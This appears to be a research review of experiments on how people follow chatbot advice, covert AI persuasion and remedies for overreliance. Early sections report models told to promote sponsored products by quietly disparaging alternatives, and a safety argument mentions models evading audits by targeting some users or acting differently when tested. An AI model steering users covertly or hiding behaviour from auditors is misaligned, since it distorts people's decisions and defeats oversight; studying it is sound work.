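Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference unless the model was given the goal of persuading shoppers. It then worked more by undermining the other books than by praising the sponsored ones. It described the other books briefly and flatly and added reservations about them, and shoppers chose a sponsored book more often in conversations where it did this. Any single reply of this kind would be hard to object to, since each reservation might be fair. One can see the bias only by comparing replies to shoppers for whom different books were sponsored.

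The warning and label lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so disclosure may have helped somewhat. But over half of the people who had seen the label still chose a sponsored book. The disclosure identified the sponsored books but did not reveal what the model had left out about the others. Salvi and colleagues also ran the disclosed and concealed conditions a few weeks after the rest, so comparisons with the earlier conditions are less secure than they would be in a single randomised trial.

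Concealment made the model less persuasive, so a company that wanted to avoid detection would lose some sales. Even so, 41% is about twice the chance level.

The experiment measures whether a chatbot can steer people, but it doesn't show that steering harms them, because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random and those books were on average as good as the others. Participants also cared little which book they got, which presumably made them easy to steer. When the researchers offered a dollar instead of the book, between 61% and 70% took the dollar, although the average book cost $7.40. The fund experiment is better evidence of harm, because people chose a worse option.

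### Persuasive techniques in ordinary replies

A model may also use persuasive language when nobody has told it to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations between five models and an artificial user, on subjects such as politics, marketing and mental health. They used another LLM to check the replies for 40 persuasive techniques. When the models had no instruction to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 replies contained at least one technique, compared with 63% of popular human answers on Reddit.

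The most common persuasion technique in the audit was "logical appeal", found in 69% of replies. By this standard, any adviser who gives reasons is persuading, so counting techniques is a poor way to detect a hidden goal. The audit involved no real users and did not examine whether the models favoured a particular outcome.

Models instructed to persuade encouraged the user to reflect in 3.7% of replies, about 18 percentage points less often than uninstructed models did. An auditor could watch for such a drop, though a change in what the model recommends would be more direct evidence of steering.

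### The safety argument from scale

These experiments matter to AI safety because of an argument about numbers:

1. People often follow a chatbot's advice when it is wrong or serves someone else.
2. They often do not notice that it is influencing them.
3. One model advises millions of people, so its errors and aims affect all of them in the same direction.
4. A flaw or hidden goal in one model could therefore change a great many decisions before anyone corrected it.

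The evidence for the first step is good when people have asked for advice. In the fund experiment, most people chose the worse fund when the chatbot promoted it, and in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people who consulted the chatbot usually accepted its wrong answers. The weak effect of covert political argument is consistent with this, but shows that the step fails for subjects that people rarely bring up.

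A more serious concern is that the results may not carry over to consequential actions. Nothing is at stake when people give an opinion in a survey, and little more was at stake in the fund and book choices. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on opinions and on behaviour were unrelated, and information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to act. But their AI also raised more real money for charity than professional canvassers did. Nobody has randomly assigned people to be steered towards a worse pension or treatment, because it would be unethical.

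The second step is also largely right, though people can notice to some degree. In the covert experiment, people rated their chatbot slightly more biased than the control group did (by 0.12 points on a five-point scale) and were a little less willing to keep using it, but they did not use it less during the eight weeks. In the conversations with expert persuaders, how much participants thought their partner had made up was almost unrelated to how much the partner actually had. Awareness may not protect people anyway, as the "Sponsored" label shows.

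To illustrate the third step, suppose a million people each ask which of two funds to buy, and every adviser is wrong 5% of the time. If each person has a different adviser and the advisers err independently, about 50,000 people get wrong advice. If they all ask one model that gives everyone the same answer, there is a 5% chance that all million get wrong advice and a 95% chance that nobody does. The average is still 50,000, but the worst case is 20 times as large. If wrong advice lowers the share of people who choose well by 29 percentage points, as in the fund experiment, it leads to about 15,000 more bad decisions with independent advisers and 290,000 more when the shared model is wrong.

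Real situations fall between these cases. A model's answers vary with the wording of the question, people use competing models, and human advisers also share errors, particularly when they earn the same commissions. A deliberate goal is worse than a shared mistake in one respect, because it is present every time and does not average out.

A model's uniformity makes it dangerous but also makes its behaviour easier to check. An auditor can put the same question to a model a thousand times, whereas no auditor could sit in on a million conversations with human advisers. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, where outside observers could detect it. This is true of a fixed instruction to promote one policy or fund. Steering would be harder to catch if the model targeted only certain users or behaved differently when it detected a test.

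The conclusion in step 4 is therefore strongest when people seek advice from a system whose operator profits from the answer and which nobody outside the company audits. Current evidence gives much less reason to worry about covert political influence. But people hold firmer views about candidates than about basic income, and if the effect is real and extends to candidates, a shift of one vote in a hundred could decide a close election.

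### What the rules on manipulation require

*Article 5* of the European Union's AI Act prohibits selling or using an AI system that deploys subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if their aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The provisional text in Algolia's *Article 5* also requires that the person make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The ban applies only if the harm is significant, which can include financial and psychological harm, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

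*Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, states that the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, that authorities must assess each case individually, and that the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are not binding. Because an effect is enough, a company cannot defend itself merely by denying that it meant to manipulate anyone, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also notes.

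An experiment with a control group can supply much of the evidence these conditions require. In the fund experiment, for instance, promoting the worse fund led about 29 in 100 people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. A court would still have to decide whether one-sided but mostly accurate argument counts as a manipulative technique, and whether the harm was significant. A loss of a few pence is plainly not significant, but excess fees on a pension over thirty years might be.

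The ban would probably not cover promoting sponsored books, because the harm was not significant, even though the model hid its intent and few people noticed. It might not cover the covert arguments about basic income either, since they changed few opinions and led to no decisions. Designers should therefore not treat legality as proof that an assistant leaves people free to decide.

Developers also publish their own safety frameworks and test results. Google published manipulation test results with its Gemini 3 Pro model card and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* extends that work to public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It measures both how often the model uses manipulative cues and whether people change their beliefs and behaviour. Both measures are necessary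 because a developer that measured only outcomes could miss a model that often uses manipulative cues without effect, and a more persuasive successor might succeed in manipulating people.

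## Following what people do after the conversation

Most of the experiments so far ended within minutes of the advice. Participants gave their final answer while the assistant's arguments were still fresh, and agreeing had few consequences for them. Outside the laboratory, someone who agrees with a chatbot that she should ask for a raise still has to ask her manager, perhaps a week later and after a friend has advised against it. People's opinions also tend to return to what they were. In the contest between AI and expert persuaders, most of the AI's effect had disappeared some months later.

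The cheapest way to find out what participants did is to ask them a few weeks later. This covers decisions from their own lives, but it depends on their memory and honesty. Researchers can also have participants make decisions with real money, so that their answer is itself an action, though usually a small one. Records of behaviour, such as prescriptions, do not depend on memory, but few researchers can get them, and they seldom include the reasons for a decision.

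### Two to three weeks after talking with GPT-4o

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had 2,302 British adults talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes and later asked whether they had followed its advice (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Participants first chose health, careers or relationships as their subject and answered 16 questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions.

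Eight of these came from switching three features of GPT-4o's instructions on or off, in every combination:

- an emphasis on safety, drawing on methods from psychological therapy
- a request for specific steps instead of general advice
- personal information about the participant, including the answers to the 16 questions

People in the ninth condition, the control group, talked about a hobby or interest with a version of GPT-4o whose only instruction was to keep to that subject. The researchers paid a higher hourly rate for the second session, two to three weeks later, and about 95% of participants came back for it.

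| What people discussed | Reported following the advice |
|---|---|
| Personal problem, all eight conditions | 75.6% |
| Personal problem, model without personal information | 73.6% |
| Personal problem, model with personal information | 77.7% |
| Hobby or interest | 59.5% |

Of the three features, only personal information detectably raised the rate, and the data are compatible with an increase of anywhere from almost zero to about 8 percentage points. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that an assistant that remembers months of conversations might have a larger effect, but the trial did not test one.

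The paper's overall rate is 75.6%, but its rates by topic are all lower, at 73.0% for health, 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers. No average of these could be as high as the overall rate, so that figure probably leaves out some participants, perhaps those who said they had received no advice.

Luettgau and colleagues also looked at whether people were more careful when more depended on the advice. They measured the severity of each problem by combining the participant's own rating with an LLM's. An LLM also rated the stakes of the main piece of advice, based on how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. People followed advice most often for problems of moderate severity and least often for the most severe problems, though the rate for these was still 62%. They also followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, and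 the researchers found no reliable relationship between the stakes and whether people followed the advice.

The paper's conclusion that people do not adjust their reliance to the possible consequences is too strong. People followed advice less often for the most severe problems, and the estimate for stakes suggests that people follow advice less as stakes rise, though this could be due to chance. Most participants also brought fairly minor problems, so the trial provides little evidence about decisions involving marriages or life savings.

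Following advice on a serious matter is only a mistake if the advice is bad. A smaller model checked every reply before participants saw it and had GPT-4o generate a new one if the reply looked harmful. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged some of them, 0.09% of all replies, potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 people would have seen one. These figures are rough because the professionals whose ratings trained the filter often disagreed about what was harmful. Still, the trial mostly shows people relying on safe advice, which is not overreliance.

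The advice did not lead to any lasting improvement in well-being, which the researchers measured by combining questionnaires on mood, sleep, anxiety and other matters into one score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than people who had discussed a hobby. In the abstract, the researchers describe this as advice temporarily reducing well-being, but in the discussion they attribute it to a brief lift from talking about hobbies. By the second session the two groups scored about the same, and the estimate is precise enough to make a sizeable lasting advantage over hobby talk unlikely. People scored slightly higher when GPT-4o had personal information than when it didn't, but no higher than the control group.

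Since everyone talked with GPT-4o, the trial cannot show whether either kind of conversation was better than none. Twenty minutes is also much less time than some people spend with chatbots.

### What it means to report following advice

The control group's chatbot had no instructions to give advice but still gave about 0.4 pieces of it per exchange, and nearly 60% of the group said they had followed its advice. Someone who talks about gardening, reads that basil is easy to grow and buys a pot can truthfully say yes. Most people will report following a chatbot's advice even when very little depends on it, so the 75.6% has to be compared with this high baseline.

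The 16-point difference between the groups does not measure GPT-4o's influence either. People with a problem received more advice, and they presumably wanted a solution more than hobbyists wanted a new hobby. But hobby advice is usually easier to follow, so the difference could understate how willing people were to act on personal advice.

Neither figure shows what people would have done without the advice. Suppose GPT-4o tells 100 people to talk to their manager and 76 later say they did. If 50 of 100 similar people who never got this advice talked to their manager in the same weeks, the advice led to about 26 conversations. If 75 of them did, it led to almost none. A researcher can estimate how many people would have acted anyway by asking a comparison group, who had the same problems but discussed something else, whether they did what the assistant recommended to the first group. Asking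 everyone what they plan to do before the conversation, as in a two-stage decision, also helps.

A single question about whether people followed "the advice" can also mislead when they received several suggestions. In conversations of the same length, people who received more suggestions were more likely to report following the advice, perhaps because they could choose the easiest one. Someone told to exercise, sleep more and see a doctor might take one walk and report having followed the advice. Researchers should list each recommendation in the follow-up and ask what the person did about it, and when.

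Participants may also have wanted to give a pleasing answer, as Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge. People who reported following the advice also reported better well-being than those who did not, and this was just as true of people who had talked about hobbies. Acting on suggestions may be good for people whatever the subject. Some people may also tend to answer both questions positively.

The answers still have some value. People who said straight after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were considerably more likely to report weeks later that they had. But both the intention and the action were self-reported, and someone who remembers saying they would act may be reluctant to admit that they didn't.

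### Giving away real money

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, avoided the problem of memory by observing the decision itself. Their participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how to split the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, some people discussed the choice with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. About a quarter of the 572 people in the analysis served as the human advisers.

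| Adviser | Average donation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | £25.8 | £21.9 to £29.7 |
| Another participant | £28.3 | £24.5 to £32.2 |
| None | £30.4 | £26.2 to £34.5 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. People nevertheless rated GPT-5.5 as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by nearly a full standard deviation on each measure. A developer who relied on these ratings would have expected GPT-5.5 to change more decisions than the human advisers did.

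The human advisers set a low standard for comparison. They were strangers with no expertise, and they wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, compared with 525 for GPT-5.5. Only 64% of the people they advised believed they were talking to a human, but the main results were the same when the researchers left out the other 36%.

The paper's title also claims that neither kind of advice changes behaviour, which is more than the data show. People who talked with GPT-5.5 gave £4.6 less than people without advice, and the true difference could plausibly range from about £10 less to £1 more. A fall of £10 would be a third of the average donation. Only the two advised groups stated a first plan, so the conversation was not the only difference between them and the group without advice.

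GPT-5.5 affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. This partly answers the objection that the *Science* study of sycophancy compared models with Reddit, because these human advisers were live, faced the same task as the model, and agreed much less often. But agreement is not obviously a fault here, since wanting to keep most of a lottery prize is not an error that an adviser ought to correct. People who saw their adviser as more agreeable also saw it as less manipulative, whether the adviser was a human or GPT-5.5.

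Maier and colleagues also put the decision to GPT-5.5 without a conversation. It gave the entire £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 tries, both when prompted as a participant and when prompted as an adviser. In the conversations, it named an amount about 64% of the time, averaging £36.7. The human advisers named an amount in a third of conversations, averaging £35.9.

The researchers attribute this to the model adapting to the user's point of view. That seems likely, but the format may also matter. When asked directly, the model has to give a number immediately, while in a conversation it can first find out what the person has in mind. Either way, a tester who had only questioned GPT-5.5 directly would have predicted that it would urge people to give everything away. In the Oxford medical trial, too, tests of the models alone poorly predicted what happened with real users.

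### Patients who asked a chatbot before seeing a doctor

Prescriptions leave a record, so researchers who study them don't have to rely on anyone's memory. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used such records to study what happens when patients consult a chatbot before seeing a doctor. For a month in the summer of 2025, a large public hospital in China's Sichuan province sent a link to an LLM-based medical chatbot to a random half of the patients who booked online with certain doctors. The main analysis covers 11,666 visits. Patients who were sent the link used the chatbot before 17% of their visits, usually sending only one message.

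When the chatbot mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time, compared with 7.8% for antibiotics and 3.8% for traditional Chinese medicine. Patients rarely brought up these subjects themselves. They mentioned ordinary medicines in 11% of their messages, while the chatbot mentioned them in 59% of its replies.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of liability, because a company risks more by recommending a drug than by recommending a test. They sent the same opening messages to six other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all of them recommended tests more freely than medicines. The rate at which the models recommended medicines without caution ranged from 10% to 56%, which suggests that developers' choices matter. But the motive is not clear from the logs, and caution about antibiotics is also sound medical advice.

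The doctors' decisions moved in the same direction as the advice:

| Outcome of the visit | Effect of offering the chatbot (percentage points) | Estimated effect of using it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | −4.6 | −27 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | −2.2 | −13 |
| Antibiotics | −1.5 | −9 |
| Any diagnostic test | +2.7 | +16 |

On average, 87% of visits ended with a prescription and 23% included a test. Total spending did not change detectably, since patients spent less on medicines and apparently more on tests.

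The second column divides the first by the share of patients who used the chatbot. For prescriptions, this gives a fall of about 27 points (4.6 ÷ 0.17), which is very large for what was usually a single reply. The calculation assumes that receiving the link had no effect on patients who ignored it. But the hospital also sent patients a message urging them to prepare with the chatbot, and that message might by itself have affected some of them. The first column doesn't need this assumption, so it is the safer guide.

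Nobody recorded what patients said to their doctors, so the experiment does not show directly whether patients requested tests or questioned prescriptions. Chen and colleagues infer that they did from differences between doctors. The effects were concentrated among doctors who said they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere, and largely absent among those who thought patients should strictly follow instructions. If doctors had instead ordered tests to protect themselves against better-informed patients, the most authoritarian doctors would probably have reacted too.

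The researchers also surveyed patients after the visit. Those with access to the chatbot were less satisfied, found communication with the doctor less smooth and reported less intention to follow the doctor's advice. Yet the hospital's records showed no material change in whether patients kept their appointments, bought the medicines or completed the tests. The paper also mentions a reduction in observed compliance, but this seems to refer to doctors' impressions. The doctors also found the patients with chatbot access easier to talk to.

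The mismatch may be partly due to who answered the survey. Only 13% of patients did, and the rate was lower among those with the chatbot (about 11%) than among comparison patients of the same doctors (13.5%). Dissatisfied patients may have been more inclined to reply. Several of the survey estimates are also imprecise. It is equally possible that patients had doubts after the consultation but took the medicine anyway, as people often do. The study needed the records to avoid concluding that chatbots make patients disobey their doctors, and it needed the survey to detect that patients may trust the consultation less.

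At later visits, patients who had been offered the chatbot still had slightly more tests (1.6 points), while the effect on prescriptions faded. It is unknown whether patients were better off. Doctors in China overprescribe, so fewer antibiotics may be an improvement, but some patients may have gone without medicines they needed. Slightly fewer patients returned within two weeks, which could mean that they had recovered or that they saw less need to come back.

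### People who would rather ask a human

Some people say they prefer human advice but still follow AI advice. *Me vs. the machine?* asked 283 people to rate their preference for AI or human advice on ten topics, from 0 for AI to 100 for a human. The average was 63, and the preference for humans was strongest on dating and relationships. In the AI Security Institute trial, about 70% of people who discussed relationships with GPT-4o reported following its advice. However, they had agreed to talk to a chatbot and had no human to turn to instead.

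Researchers at City, University of London, compared people's preferences for AI or human advice with how they used that advice. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2024) reports two experiments with 716 people whose earnings depended on their investments. In each round, participants chose how much to invest, received advice from an AI or a human, and chose again. They gave both kinds of advice similar weight, even if they preferred human advice. Only people with a strong preference gave more weight to the source they favoured.

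A poster on the same experiments, Musso (2023), reports an average weight of advice of 0.43 in the first one, which is within the usual range for human advice in the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues. The average preference was only 57 on a scale where 50 meant indifference, so most participants had little aversion. People's stated intention to take the advice predicted their behaviour better than their stated preference between advisers, so intention is the better question for a designer who has room for only one.

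The preference for human advice sometimes persists. *Man vs. Machine* (Stradi and Verdickt, 2024) reports four experiments with 3,600 Americans, in which investors changed their expectations less when an analyst's forecast incorporated AI because they found the forecast less credible. People may discount advice from a professional who uses AI more than advice from an AI. None of these investment experiments let people talk with an assistant, which could have addressed the doubts that make them prefer a human.

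### Why advice changed some decisions and not others

These results conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Suppose someone plans to donate £30, GPT-5.5 replies that £30 is a thoughtful choice, and the person donates £30. Two weeks later, they could truthfully report having followed the advice, but the donation experiment would record no change. The more an assistant agrees with its users, the further apart these two measures will be. The same kind of conversation could therefore produce a rate of 75.6% in one study and no detectable effect in another.

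It also matters whether the adviser promotes a particular choice. Average behaviour shifts most when the advice points the same way for most people. The hospital's chatbot recommended tests to nearly everyone it discussed them with. In the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, the chatbot had to promote one fund, and many people chose that fund even when it was the worse one. GPT-5.5 was not told to argue for any particular donation, and it mostly endorsed what people already had in mind.

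The third difference is how firmly people had decided beforehand. How much to donate depends largely on personal values, and participants' first plans explained about two thirds of the variation in their final donations. By contrast, two thirds of patients' messages described symptoms and asked what was wrong, so most patients had no settled view for the chatbot to confirm. People comparing funds had no obvious favourite either, because they had to calculate which was cheaper.

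The kind of decision probably matters as well. A donor gives up money, while a patient who wants a test only has to ask for it, and many of GPT-4o's suggestions may have required no more than a phone call. These explanations fit the results, but the studies also differed in model, country and length of conversation, and none varied how firmly people had made up their minds. The AI Security Institute came closest to testing the effect of pushing people when it instructed the model to give specific steps, but this did not detectably increase how many people reported following the advice.

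An adviser may affect people even when it doesn't change their decisions. In the sycophancy study, people who had talked with an agreeing AI were more certain that they were in the right, and someone who is more certain of a plan may be harder to talk out of it later. Average donations don't measure this, so a researcher would have to ask people how certain they are before and after the conversation, then give them a good reason to reconsider a few weeks later and see who does.

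## Reducing overreliance without losing the benefit of advice

A company could end overreliance on its assistant by switching it off, but users would lose the right advice along with the wrong. A remedy has to make people reject more wrong advice without making them reject an equal amount of right advice. What counts is the number of decisions, not percentage points. The change in right final answers is

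(change in RSR × cases where only the person was right) + (change in RAIR × cases where only the AI was right).

The more accurate the assistant, the larger the second group of cases, and the less RAIR a remedy can afford to lose.

### How a remedy can look good and fail

In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people in Japan each made 50 yes/no predictions with advice from one, three or five AIs. In one task, they judged from a short profile whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year. With three AIs, participants' reliance depended heavily on whether the AIs agreed.

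| Three advisers, income task | RAIR | RSR | RAIR ÷ (1 − RSR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.14 |
| Two against one | 0.46 | 0.60 | 1.15 |

When people were shown a dissenting opinion, they kept their right answers nearly three times as often, which raised RSR, but they accepted right advice only half as often. The ratio in the last column hardly moved, so they had become harder to influence without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. A designer who looked only at RSR might miss this and conclude that showing a dissenting opinion works very well.

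In the earlier example of 100 decisions, only the AI was right in 25 and only the person in 15. Moving from the first row to the second would lower the number of right final answers from about 71 to about 66. (The advisers split on different profiles from those on which they agreed, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic and do not measure the effect of adding a dissenter.)

Interventions that reduce overreliance often don't help people rely on advice appropriately. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested three interventions on 400 people: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, according to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). Some participants also became more confident after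 relying inappropriately.

### Reasons and sources

A chatbot's explanation might reveal that its answer is wrong, and links let people check the answer against sources the model did not write. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both with 308 Americans. Each person answered eight yes/no questions about odd facts, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a fixed reply prepared with GPT-4o in 2024. The replies were right half the time, and came with or without an explanation and with or without three links.

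The second-to-last column of the table shows the share of final answers that were correct in the experiment. The last column estimates that share for an assistant that is correct 90% of the time, assuming people would agree with correct and incorrect answers as often as they did in the experiment.

| Reply contained | Agreed when AI right | Agreed when AI wrong | Accuracy, AI right 50% | Accuracy, AI right 90% |
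|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 53% | 69% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 52% | 74% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Adding sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, so sources reduced overreliance without losing the benefit of advice.

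Sources alone did best in the experiment, but by these figures, adding an explanation helps once the assistant is right more than about 57% of the time. Most products should therefore keep their explanations and add sources.

Sources help little unless people open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source still answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but ignored them. Those who clicked may also have been more careful to begin with, which could explain some of the gap. Opening sources roughly doubled the time per question, from 1.1 to 2.1 minutes.

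The links were also unusually good, because the pages tended to be accurate even though the researchers had asked an AI search engine to justify the wrong answer. A reader could therefore catch the error by checking them. When a bad page has misled a model, the model will cite that page, so checking the link may not reveal the error. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they support a claim poorly. In the fact-checking experiment by Yazan and colleagues, visits to ordinary websites did not predict accuracy.

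Three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, such as a claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures of 213 million out of 430 million. People agreed with these wrong answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The questions with contradictory explanations may also have differed in other ways. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting contradictions for users but did not test this. The idea seems sensible, since most people accepted the answers despite the contradictions.

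### Saying how sure the answer is

Telling users that an answer is doubtful should prompt them to check it. An earlier experiment, also led by Sunnie Kim, tested different ways of expressing that doubt (Kim, Liao and colleagues, *I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024). In it, 404 people answered eight medical questions and could search the web. Most saw replies based on Microsoft's Copilot in Bing from July 2023, which were right on four of the eight questions. For one group, a random half of the replies opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal versions, such as "It's not clear, but".

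First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People with no AI were 74.2% accurate, so the first-person hedges mostly undid the harm of an AI that was wrong half the time. They also made people less willing to use the system (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges), which gives companies a reason to leave them out.

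Among participants who saw first-person hedges, a hedge lowered accuracy by 3.0 points (from 92.2% to 89.2%) when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points (from 43.6% to 52.0%) when the AI was wrong. Hedging therefore improves overall accuracy only if the hedged answers are right less than about 74% of the time, or 8.4 ÷ (8.4 + 3.0). This estimate is rough because it comes from an exploratory analysis, but it shows why an assistant should not hedge everything it writes.

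The hedges in that experiment were random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) varied whether the stated confidence matched the accuracy of the advice. In the study, 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles, each before and after seeing scripted advice. The advice was right on ten puzzles and was labelled as high, medium or low confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 points after advice when the labels matched (high for right answers, low for wrong ones), but by only 2 points when they were reversed.

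The paper reports reliance as odds, which convert into the following rates.

| Stated confidence | Took right advice after a wrong first answer (RAIR) | Gave up a right first answer after wrong advice (1 − RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| High | 65% | 32% |
| Low | 14% | 12% |

People accepted right advice about twice as often as wrong advice when it was labeled high, and rejected nearly all advice when it was labeled low. Changing a label from high to low lowered RAIR by 51 points and raised RSR by 19, so a low label helps overall only when the person alone is right almost three times as often as the AI alone is.

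Each label appeared on different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, and no group saw advice without labels. The gap between 20 and 2 points may therefore be partly due to differences between the puzzles. "Calibrated" also has a stricter meaning here than usual. A model that is right on 70% of questions and states 70% confidence every time is calibrated in the ordinary sense, but its confidence doesn't help users tell which answers to doubt. A designer needs a model whose confidence is clearly lower on its wrong answers.

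Users may misread even a good confidence score. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she did not need to. An experiment with 5,151 people measured their impressions of replies but not their decisions. Confidence and source indicators had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy a reply seemed, and these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the reply was right.

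### Marking the doubtful part

Readers who see a warning about a whole reply do not know which parts to check. In their second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues instead coloured individual measurements. They gave 120 people the car-buying task with a search tool built on GPT-3. For two of the three groups, the tool showed a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. One of these groups also saw the more probable measurements in green.

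On the task where the first reply was likely to be wrong, accuracy was 26% without colours, 58% with red and green, and 53% with red alone. The colours worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. Among those who began by asking for a full comparison, 15 of 31 with colours asked a meaningful follow-up question on the difficult task, compared with 5 of 24 on an easy one. The colours added some time but did not significantly reduce satisfaction.

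However, the researchers had given GPT-3 the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the difficult task, so asking again produced the right figures. An ordinary model might repeat its mistake. The researchers also made sure that the errors coincided with low probabilities. The experiment shows that people respond to a well-placed mark, but a real product would have to place the mark correctly and give people somewhere reliable to check.

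Accuracy on the easy tasks was similar in all three groups, which suggests that the colours did not discourage people from accepting right answers. But with about 80 easy decisions per group, the experiment could have missed a substantial drop in accuracy. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% would take about 430 decisions per group.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a newer and larger experiment, had less encouraging results. Marking uncertainty word by word increased agreement with the AI without helping people detect errors, possibly because readers took the unmarked words as verified. Marking uncertainty at the level of relations, a coarser method, made people open fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the AI's uncertainty markings. Designers should therefore mark only the few facts the answer depends on, and test whether people then check them.

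### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that people must complete before they can accept the AI's output. The simplest is to ask users for their own answer first, as in a two-stage decision. This requires no change to the model, but people may resent it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which the steps that most reduced overreliance often frustrated people.

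Ghosh and colleagues compared two kinds of question with 214 people who reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had prepared for five writing tasks. For three of the tasks, the plan contained a planted error. One group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither.

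Overreliance was lowest with the question about assumptions and highest with the what-if question. No other difference in overreliance was significant, so the experiment does not show that either question works better than no question. People who considered assumptions had the highest raw accuracy, but in the paper's adjusted analysis their odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of people without a question (p = .002). The differences between tasks are also reversed in that analysis, so it most likely coded accurate answers as inaccurate. If so, the analysis would support the assumptions question, but the evidence is weak until the researchers resolve the discrepancy.

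The questions did not detectably increase overall mental effort. People found the assumptions question alone less demanding than both questions together. They rated the combination most helpful, although it had no measured benefit.

The content of the question evidently matters. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, prompting people to revisit their own reasons did not improve reliance either.

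### Asking more than one AI

Several advisers can help because one may catch another's mistake. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time, and a majority of five is right 84% of the time. Tsuchiya and Baba used statistical models that were each right on exactly 70% of the cases, with explanations written by GPT-4o. All the models for a task had learned from the same data, so they probably made many of the same errors, as chatbots trained on similar text may.

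Three advisers raised accuracy in the income task from about 71% to 74%, and also helped people predict whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. They made no significant difference to predictions of whether a defendant would reoffend. Five advisers were no better than three on any task. When the five advisers split three to two, their advice did not improve people's accuracy.

Most of the paper's participants probably treated agreement among advisers as evidence, which is reasonable as long as the advisers do not share the same error. The paper attributes part of their deference to pressure to conform. Some participants said that repeated agreement felt pressuring, but average ratings of pressure were below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6 and were related to switching in only one of the nine groups.

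The paper also recommends showing minority views, because a single dissenter among five made people less likely to follow the majority. In the reoffending task, however, when one adviser dissented, people were less likely to accept good advice (RAIR fell from 0.68 to 0.35) and no more likely to resist bad advice (RSR was 0.58 without a dissenter and 0.50 with one), though the comparison again involves different cases. Disagreement also lowered their confidence, and several opinions take longer to read than one.

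### What each remedy depends on

Almost all of this evidence comes from studies of static advice. Participants in the experiments on sources, confidence labels, forcing functions and panels saw fixed replies, and the car-buying tool answered queries but could not hold a conversation. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out that such experiments isolate one cue at a time, while real conversations combine several. The last column of the table is therefore a judgment rather than a finding about how each remedy would probably fare.

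| Remedy | What the model must do | What the user must do | In a long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | cite pages that bear on the claim | open and read them | each new claim needs its own link |
| Hedges and confidence labels | be less sure when it is wrong | understand what "sure" means | people may forget an early hedge |
| Marked figures | be less sure of the wrong figures | check what is marked | marks accumulate and lose force |
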